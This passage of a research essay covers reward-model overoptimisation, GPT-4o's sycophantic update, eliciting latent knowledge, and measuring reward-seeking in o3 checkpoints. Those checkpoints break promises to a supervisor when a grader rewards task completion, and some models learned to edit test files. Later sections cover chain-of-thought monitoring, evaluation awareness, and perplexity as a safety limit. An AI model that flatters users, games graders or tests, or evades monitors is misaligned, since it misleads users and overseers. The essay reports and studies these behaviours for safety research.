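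Independent, light-tailed errors alone wouldn't reverse the rise, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, such as very long ones.

In this experiment, the gold score is the target by definition, so the labels can't misrepresent it. All the damage comes from copying the labels imperfectly. Gao and colleagues say that a mismatch between labels and what people intend is another source of overoptimisation, which their set-up doesn't capture. With human raters, then, a model could start to get worse at what people want while the raters' approval is still rising.

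Some newer methods train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that these methods overoptimise too, and that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits them well. It uses GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score.

### How much do more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In simplified form, the best achievable gain is proportional to

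√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of log *M* and *K* is smaller sets the limit. With 300,000 comparisons, log *M* is about 12.6, so a *K* above that brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

They tested how the results depend on the number of comparisons, *M*, by varying it from 600 to 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold score each reward model reached grew roughly in line with √log *M*. For the smallest reward model, √log *M* explained 99% of the variation in these peak scores, and log *M* did almost as well, while a straight line in *M* explained 57%.

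The gain grows very slowly. If it is exactly proportional to √log *M*, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. Doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion. Reassuringly, the peak keeps rising, at least over the range they tested.

Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and the training of a chatbot to future work. Their experiments selected or reweighted answers that an existing model had written. As in Gao's experiments, the labels came from the gold scorer, so the results show how well a reward model learns the labels, not whether the labels contain everything that matters.

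### Training, selecting and rewriting the prompt

Developers can also raise a score by rewriting the prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every request. Wahi compares this with training the model's weights and with selecting among its answers. In one production system, a new prompt had the model use an AI judge's preferred vocabulary, and the share of the model's explanations that the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model's job was to identify defects, and its precision at that didn't change.

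Wahi tests whether a small change to a prompt is safer than retraining, using a calculation about a system that can give only five answers.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Average quality starts at about 0.31. Scorer A's worst mistakes are on rare answers, so finding them takes a lot of searching. Best-of-10 sampling returns the bad answer e about 5% of the time, but best-of-1,000 returns it 99% of the time. As the number of samples *n* grows, average quality rises to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10. Scorer B overrates the worthless answer a, which is common, so best-of-10 returns it 99.9% of the time.

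Wahi represents prompt changes as a limited shift in the five probabilities. With scorer A, quality ends at about 0.60 because the limit keeps the probabilities from concentrating on answer e. With scorer B, quality can fall to about 0.04 under the same limit. Limiting how far a system can shift therefore protects it only from mistakes that would require a larger shift.

The calculation shows why a limit on edits to a prompt isn't equivalent to a divergence penalty, because a one-line instruction can change behaviour a great deal. But people can read a prompt and restore the old version, which is harder to do with a change spread across billions of weights. The calculation doesn't rank the three methods by risk or show how real prompts or real training behave, and Wahi reports no new experiments with language models.

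Wahi also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which selecting answers with an imperfect scorer can lead to steady improvement, immediate decline, or decline followed by recovery, as well as the familiar rise and fall. A developer who sees early improvement can't tell from the score alone which of these patterns the system is following.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI had these problems publicly in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

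OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that, together, these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

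A new signal can do this without anyone touching the old one. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 2 points higher on user feedback. If feedback has a weight of 0.3, flattery loses by 0.4 points overall. If the weight is 0.6, it wins by 0.2. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.)

Before the release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for it. The company released the model on the basis of the good test and trial results, despite the testers'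 concerns.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. But the company still had no measure of sycophancy when it released the model. It was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, though that research wasn't yet part of the release process.

The user trial may well have been accurate about what it measured. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records that someone enjoyed a flattering answer, but not whether the answer leaves them worse off a month later. This resembles the gap between what Twitter users engaged with and what they said they wanted, except that the ChatGPT users had explicitly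 approved of the answers.

In that first account, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, to change its training and instructions to discourage sycophancy, and to let more users test models before release. The fuller account focused on how the company makes decisions. OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and committed to blocking a launch over behavioural problems even when it can't measure them precisely and user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce even subtle updates.

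These changes are sensible, but the commitment to act on qualitative warnings seems more important to me than the new test, because experienced testers may notice a problem nobody has named yet, while a sycophancy test covers the one that occurred last time. Testers can be wrong too, though, and a company that blocked a release whenever they felt vaguely uneasy would release very little.

The two accounts don't establish how much each change contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious way to measure that signal's effect.

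### Reporting the facts or predicting the judge

A rater who can't check something might ask the AI system about it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why the usual way of training a system to answer may not work. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. One such sequence might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. To predict that footage correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering.

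The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a part of the network that uses the AI's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on easy cases, where people can be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The *direct translator* finds what the AI has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
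- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer.

In the easy cases, people's conclusions are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. When the tampering is too clever for people to detect, the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, while the simulator's is that it is safe. This is a form of underspecification, because the labels don't determine which reporter the developers get.

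Mistakes in the labels make training favour the simulator. Suppose people watch 1,000 videos and misjudge ten of them. A perfect simulator matches all 1,000 labels, but a perfect translator matches only 990. More careful labelling removes that advantage, but both then match the labels equally well, so training still doesn't favour the translator.

One way to tell the two reporters apart is to find cases where they must behave differently. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal based on two situations with identical footage. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. The simulator has to give the same answers in both because it works from the footage. Under the proposal, training would reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening.

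*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a training method that uses only feedback on a system's behaviour can't guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The method may instead produce a system that simulates the evaluation. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine what happens inside a model, or the possibility that ordinary training usually produces honest systems for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

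*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues that recent evidence makes the gap an empirical matter as well as a theoretical one. For example, researchers working without labels have found patterns in language models' internal activity that track whether statements are true. This suggests that models can hold relevant knowledge that they don't reliably express. But a model could fail to express what it knows for many reasons, so the finding doesn't show that the model is simulating a human judge.

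### Does reinforcement learning make models side with their grader?

The human simulator is a hypothesis about how a system answers questions, while *reward-seeking* is a related worry about everything a system does. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what its *grader*, the process that scores its outputs, will reward. This differs from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw, perhaps through a narrow habit such as skipping difficult tests. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the model may behave well for as long as its grader rewards good behaviour.

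*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the research by Højmark and colleagues, gives an example. A version of OpenAI's o3 model was asked for a random odd number, but a stray note indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. But a single transcript doesn't show how common this is, and a model may treat such a note as a test.

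Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed before testing them. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies tend to write in the style they associate with the grader, they are following the grader's preference over the users'. If the documents didn't give users the opposite preference, a model might adopt the grader's style because it assumes users want it too.

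The researchers applied this method to four versions of o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the versions differed much less.

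They also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The invented documents said either that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completing tasks | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
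|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it saw any of the documents, so telling it that the grader rewarded completing tasks did little to increase its promise-breaking. Telling it that the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the promise-breaking. The model's honesty seems to depend on what it expects to be rewarded for. This could help anyone who can reward honesty reliably, but raters and tests can't check everything.

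Højmark and colleagues tested the method on the two Redwood Research models that had learned to edit test files. On short coding tasks, one model shifted towards the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. The method also mostly worked on models the researchers had deliberately trained to please a particular party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

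All the evidence for an increase during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaves. They also don't show whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Training on invented documents may change more than the intended beliefs, and the researchers had to refine the documents extensively to get reliable results. If the method found no reward-seeking in a new model, it would be hard to tell whether the model didn't seek reward or the documents hadn't worked.

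## Does learning to predict human text capture what nobody specified?

Before raters or tests score a chatbot, its network goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict a huge amount of text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nobody gives the network a list of what people care about, but the text is full of people praising, blaming, warning and apologising. Predicting what they will write next may require learning a good deal about what matters to them. This possibility is the best objection to the premise that part of the target is usually missing from the data or the objective, because it suggests that one simple objective could cover distinctions no developer thought to mention.

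### How prediction rewards a distinction nobody listed

Suppose a collection of stories contains two equally common kinds of scene. In one, a mountain guide knows that a slope is dangerous but tells skiers it is safe. In the other, the guide tells them the same thing but honestly believes it. The skiers later find out, and the next word is either "furious" or "forgiving". After a lie, it is "furious" 80% of the time, and after a mistake, 20% of the time.

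A model that treats the two scenes alike does best by giving each word a probability of 50%, for an average loss of about 0.69 on that word. A model that distinguishes lies from mistakes can give one of the words a probability of 80% after one scene and 20% after the other, which lowers its average loss to about 0.50. Training therefore favours the model that makes the moral distinction, even though honesty isn't part of the objective.

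More generally, take any distinction D that a reader could draw from the earlier text. The most that drawing it can reduce the expected loss is

H(next token | the rest of the context) − H(next token | the rest of the context, D)

where H, the entropy, is the lowest expected loss that any model could reach with that information. This difference is never negative, and it is zero only if D has no bearing on what people write next. The designers of a recommender have to decide which attributes go into its objective. With a language model, they choose the text, and every distinction that affects the wording comes with it.

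### Wishes and fragile values

The claim that human values are too intricate to write down is older than language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made it in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagines someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. This person has an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that makes chosen outcomes more probable, and sets it to increase the mother's distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body out of the building.

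Specifying that she must be alive would rule out that outcome, but she could still survive with terrible injuries. Each new condition leaves other bad outcomes open. Yudkowsky concludes that the only safe wish is to ask a genie to do whatever the wisher *should* wish for, and such a genie would already have to share the wisher's values.

*Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that omitting a single component of human values could lose nearly everything of value. Without boredom, for example, people might spend eternity replaying one perfect experience. The essay also suggests that if someone began to alter an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting world would fall rapidly.

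It's hard to dispute that a full description of what people value would be long, but it's less clear that a slightly wrong description would be nearly worthless. That would require values to combine more like a product than a sum. The AI researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples of "slightly different" values are rather specific. Removing boredom is a drastic change, and most people's values differ a little from their neighbours' without either side finding the other's ideal world worthless.

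### Barnett's argument

By 2023, anyone could ask GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, whether blowing up a building is a good way to get someone out of it. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) asks whether MIRI's leading writers should therefore have become more optimistic. His reasoning has three steps:

1. MIRI's writers had expected it to be hard to give a computer an explicit function that rates outcomes about as ordinary people would.
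2. GPT-4 comes close to being such a function.
3. This part of the alignment problem has therefore turned out easier than they expected.

Barnett argues that developers now have something they can consult about which outcomes people would want, and that they didn't have to write it by hand. He stresses that he isn't accusing MIRI of having thought that AI systems wouldn't understand human values. He also isn't arguing that GPT-4 cares about those values.

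Yudkowsky disputes the first step. He says his essay was about the complexity of the values that have to get inside an AI, which even a perfect black box for judging outcomes wouldn't change. He says he wasn't predicting how well a language model would answer moral questions. However, the Outcome Pump does its damage because its owner has no good formula to give it, and a language model's verdicts would be a much better formula than distance. In 2007, it was also reasonable to think that only a superintelligent system could supply such verdicts, and that consulting it might be too dangerous, but language models supplied them before any system was superintelligent.

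The second step depends on how people use the verdicts. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is terrible but wrongly gets top marks from a model. Someone who asks the model about a single plan will almost never encounter the error. A system that generates a million plans and carries out the highest-rated one will have about 100 of these terrible plans among its candidates, and may well pick one. A single wrong rating leads to the crash in Cross and colleagues' railway example for the same reason. So GPT-4's judgement could be adequate for interpreting a request and still be a poor thing to maximise.

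### Knowing and caring

The most common reply to Barnett is that knowing what people value is different from acting on it. Con artists may understand their victims' hopes very well. Pretraining does not favour decent behaviour, because the loss treats every token the same way, whether it comes from a fraudster's email or a nurse's advice. A pretrained model can continue a text as many different kinds of people would, and later training has to determine which of them a chatbot resembles.

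In Højmark and colleagues' experiments on o3, the late version presumably understood promises equally well throughout, but whether it kept one depended largely on what it believed the grader would reward.

Training can also produce an aim other than the one people meant to reward. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to get a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. An AI system trained to make people happy could go wrong similarly if it learned several unrelated aims that happened to make people happy during training. Or it could learn the single aim of making people happy, but with a concept of happiness that differs from the human one in extreme cases. A more accurate concept of happiness would correct that difference only if training connected the system's aim to it, and might not affect a system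 with unrelated aims at all.

Still, knowledge may make caring easier to train, because later training would only have to point to a concept the model already has. Yudkowsky's own figure for describing worthwhile happiness from scratch is 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 yes-or-no choices. If a model already has a million concepts, including the right one, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no choices are enough to pick it out, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

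It is hard to find examples that separate the right concept from similar ones, such as "honest" from "honest as far as the rater can tell". This is the same problem as telling the direct translator from the human simulator. Barnett's point makes it likely that a good concept is among the candidates, but not that training will select it.

### What would separate the positions?

Testing a model's moral judgement won't settle the dispute, since both sides expect capable models to do well. Comparing models' answers with their behaviour would be more informative. Researchers could ask a model whether an action is wrong, then give it a task in which the same action earns a reward and seems unlikely to be noticed. If the gap between its answers and its behaviour shrank as models became more capable, that would support the view that knowledge makes alignment easier. If the gap grew with further reinforcement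 learning, that would support Yudkowsky's view. However, a capable model may recognise the task as a test.

Another experiment would have a system search for plans that a language model rates very highly, then have people examine those plans carefully. If the plans were as good as their ratings, the model would be doing more than interpreting requests. If people found many of them terrible, that would support the worry about maximising the model's ratings.

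Neither experiment would show what happens with systems far more capable than people, the case that worries Yudkowsky most. So it is hard to refute him with results from current models, and equally hard for him to claim that his view predicted their good behaviour.

### What people don't write down

People leave many things unsaid because they are obvious, but a language model can learn much of this from what never appears in text. For example, although cake recipes don't tell the cook to leave out squid, a model trained on thousands of them will assign squid a very low probability as the next ingredient.

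Omissions are more serious when they distort the text or leave no trace in it. Suppose a slope slides on 10 of 1,000 winter days, and people write about all ten slides but only 20 of the quiet days. One in three accounts describes a slide, although the true risk is 1%. A model that predicts these accounts perfectly has learned how often people *write* about slides. It could correct for this if other texts gave the real frequency, but for many subjects no such text exists.

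People rarely write down some kinds of knowledge, such as how a weak layer of snow feels under a ski pole. Some people write very little, so a model learns about them mainly from what others write. What people write may also differ from what they would endorse after thinking it over. If anonymous comments on some subject are mostly cruel, a model that predicts them well will predict mostly cruel comments. Even a perfect predictor of text would therefore model people's writing directly and their values only indirectly.

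### Rare matters and the average

Other distinctions are in the text but come up so seldom that they hardly affect the average loss. Suppose one token in ten million depends on a subtle point about consent. A model that has missed the point gives the right token a probability of 10%, and a model that has grasped it gives 90%. The difference in loss on that token is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Averaged over all the text, it is

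2.2 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.00000022

A model could learn 2,000 distinctions of this kind and lower its average loss by only 0.00044, too little to show up reliably when the loss is reported to three decimal places.

The model may still be able to learn these rare points. A training set of ten trillion tokens would contain a million examples of the point about consent, which may be plenty for a large network. But a network with limited capacity reduces its loss more by learning something common, so it is likely to neglect rare points first, just as the best compression neglects a quantity that contributes little to the total error. The average loss won't show whether the model has learned the point about consent, so someone who cares about it has to test for it separately.

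### Perplexity as a measure of intelligence

The average loss of a pretrained model has recently become the subject of a policy dispute. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed it as a way to compare AI companies' models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. For a text of N tokens, the formula is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

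where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all N tokens. *Perplexity* is e raised to this power.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the perplexity calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model is given "I" and assigns probabilities of 1/10 to "really", 1/2 to "like" and 1/20 to "chocolate" in turn. The negative logarithms are about 2.3, 0.7 and 3.0. Their average, the log-perplexity, is about 2.0, so the perplexity is about 7.4. The model's average uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens each time.

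Pachocki regards modern AI mainly as training a compressor on a very large body of data, and most other methods as ways to harness the resulting intelligence. Compression and prediction are equivalent because a good code assigns short strings of bits to probable tokens. A log-perplexity of 0.904 corresponds to about 1.30 bits per token, and a log-perplexity of 0.761 corresponds to about 1.10, so the better model can store the same tokens in about 16% less space. Anything that helps a model predict, such as grammar or the logic of a program, also helps it compress.

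A benchmark stops being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly, and it covers only the tasks its makers chose. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of both companies' posts, Pachocki argues that perplexity summarises broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate so easily. It can also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. He proposes that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

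To support this, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post from the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until early 2026 and about 0.156 per year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Values for some of the models are below, with capability scores that Anthropic calculated by combining many benchmarks.

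| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | Not available |

The measurements themselves are in some doubt. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts Ord is right but thinks it possible. He also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. This limits the value of perplexity as an early warning, because a sharp fall can suggest that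 something new is coming but not whether it will be better proofs or better cyberattacks.

The choice of text matters too. A model that scores well on OpenAI's code has probably learned a lot about reasoning, since writing programs requires it, but code rarely describes situations like a guide lying to skiers. The drop from 0.904 to 0.761 is therefore weak evidence that the newer models understand people better, and even weaker evidence about how they treat people.

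### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomes OpenAI's openness, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

Models with nearly the same loss can differ in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same log-perplexity, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's capability scale. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less, so a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

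To some extent this is true by construction, since a measure taken before reinforcement learning can't include what reinforcement learning adds. The two measures agree much better among Anthropic's recent models:

| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
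| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Only the August model is out of order. We would expect this pattern if loss tracks ability fairly well while later training stays similar, but stops tracking it when a company changes that training a great deal, as OpenAI did between GPT-4o and o3.

The capability score is also a proxy, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the index's method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. It gives each model a single number for capability and each benchmark one for difficulty, and fits an S-shaped curve between them. They call the single number an over-simplification and note that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations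 and OpenAI's in their public ones, so the scores aren't strictly comparable between the companies.

OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in 2026, but capability indices showed no matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from three METR researchers. Models also differ in how well they use long outputs, for instance by reasoning step by step before they answer. Benchmarks usually allow this, so better use of long outputs can raise scores while the loss hardly moves. If OpenAI's earlier progress came mostly from better use of outputs and its recent progress more from pretraining, capability could have grown steadily throughout. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, in a note that METR has reviewed less thoroughly than its research reports.

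### Two scales that don't match

OpenAI's best released model has a log-perplexity of 0.761, and Anthropic's has a loss of 0.237. The companies used different texts, and some texts are much easier to predict than others, so we can't conclude from the lower number that Anthropic's model predicts text better.

The way text is divided into tokens can also change the perplexity. Suppose a model's losses on a passage add up to 60. If the passage is 60 tokens long, the log-perplexity is 1.0 and the perplexity is 2.7. If another system cuts the passage into 40 longer tokens and the total loss stays the same, the figures are 1.5 and 4.5, although the prediction is no worse. This could affect even comparisons between one company's models. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

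Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this second problem. Solving the first would require a shared text that none of the companies had trained on. Until they agree on one, each company's curve is mainly useful for comparing its own models, and any common limit would have to be set at a separate number for each company.

### What a limit would do to later training

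Kaplan's other objections concern what companies would do if loss were used as a limit. A company would then want its score to look bad, rather than good as on a benchmark, and 机器之心 reports several ways to arrange this. The company could, for example, change how training winds down or leave a mismatch between the format of the test text and that of the training data. A model with a loss of 0.732 would reach the safe side of a limit at 0.75 if its typical probability for the correct token fell only from about 48% to 47%.

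This would cost the company very little, because customers don't pay for the raw pretrained model, and later training could restore whatever they do pay for. To make a model look worse on a capability index, the company would have to either sell a worse product or misreport the results, which an auditor could more easily catch.

The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. They could start from a smaller pretrained model and give it much more reinforcement learning, or move some text prediction into that later stage, where it wouldn't count towards the limit. Kaplan thinks this shift would be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can, under heavy optimisation, strengthen misaligned behaviour and the pursuit of scores for their own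 sake.

As evidence, he cites an automated audit of four models that went through later training at about the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

This bears on the dispute between Barnett and his critics. If models that predict text better also learn good behaviour more readily from later training, knowing human values does seem to help a model care about them. But the evidence covers only four models, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for awareness that it was being evaluated. Its result could reflect better values or better recognition of audits, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

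Stronger pretraining could also make models harder to monitor. Developers monitor many models partly by reading their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before answering. OpenAI has found that as their loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing any reasoning, which would leave monitors less to read. Kaplan concedes this, and adds that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. He replies that better pretraining will also improve the models that do the monitoring, which may be true, but even a better monitor can't read reasoning that a model hasn't written.

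Kaplan has objections to loss, but he prefers it to training compute, which some laws already use as a measure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that were among the most capable in the world. Better algorithms have weakened the link between computing power and ability, but loss still reflects the improvement.

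Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track it alongside capability indices, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to have much the same access as staff so that they can test the strongest models before release. Both companies have committed to hosting such evaluators. The evaluators could examine a model after reinforcement learning, when its pretraining loss no longer reflects everything it can do.

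## Do AI test scores measure what they are named after?

Capability indices like Anthropic's combine many benchmark results, and outside evaluators also use benchmarks to examine finished models. Most benchmarks are named after something nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning, bias or skill at writing software. When a model gets 90% on a reasoning test, a buyer or regulator wants to know how well it reasons, but the percentage only measures how it did on those questions under that scoring rule. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test score is evidence about the thing the test is named after.

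### What psychologists asked of their tests

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain that construct validity matters whenever people treat a test as a measure of a quality that no agreed procedure defines. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together perfectly, and 0 means neither helps predict the other.) That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but someone who calls it a test of anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as that the test picks out students who care a lot about academic success.

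In further studies from the example, the scores also correlate with how tense a student seems to his friends (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains these results as a whole better than ambition does, but a new result could still weaken the case for it.

Researchers look for several kinds of evidence that a test measures what it is named after. One is *content validity*, which means that the questions are a fair sample of the whole subject. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AI benchmarks that reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. The people who set it choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

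A score has *predictive validity* if it forecasts something people care about. In early 2025, the best models could independently resolve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. Yet METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. Reading the benchmark as a forecast of faster work would have been wrong for those developers. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), more recent models seem to speed developers up. The true speedup is probably larger than the raw data suggest, because some developers declined to take part or left some of their work out of the study.

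*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced the other two kinds. A test has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other tests of the same thing that use different methods. For example, a multiple-choice test of honesty should rank AI models in much the same order as a test based on long conversations. A test has *discriminant validity* if it doesn't agree too closely with tests of different things. If a bias test ranked models in exactly the same order as a mathematics test, it would probably reveal little about bias.

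Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a failure is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its parts covered memory for faces, sense of humour and recognising states of mind. These parts correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, but at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. The results did not support the idea that social intelligence was a separate ability.

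Every score reflects the method of measurement as well as the trait. In one early study, ratings of teachers' intelligence and of the quality of their voices had a correlation of 0.63, probably more because of raters' overall impressions than any real link between the two.

### How benchmark makers define their subject

Bean and colleagues reviewed how far the makers of language-model benchmarks follow this advice. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and used keywords and a language model to narrow them down to 522. Then 29 experts selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark, and they answered a standard list of questions about each one.

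| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Took all questions from data that were readily available | 12.3% |
| Chose at least some questions at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

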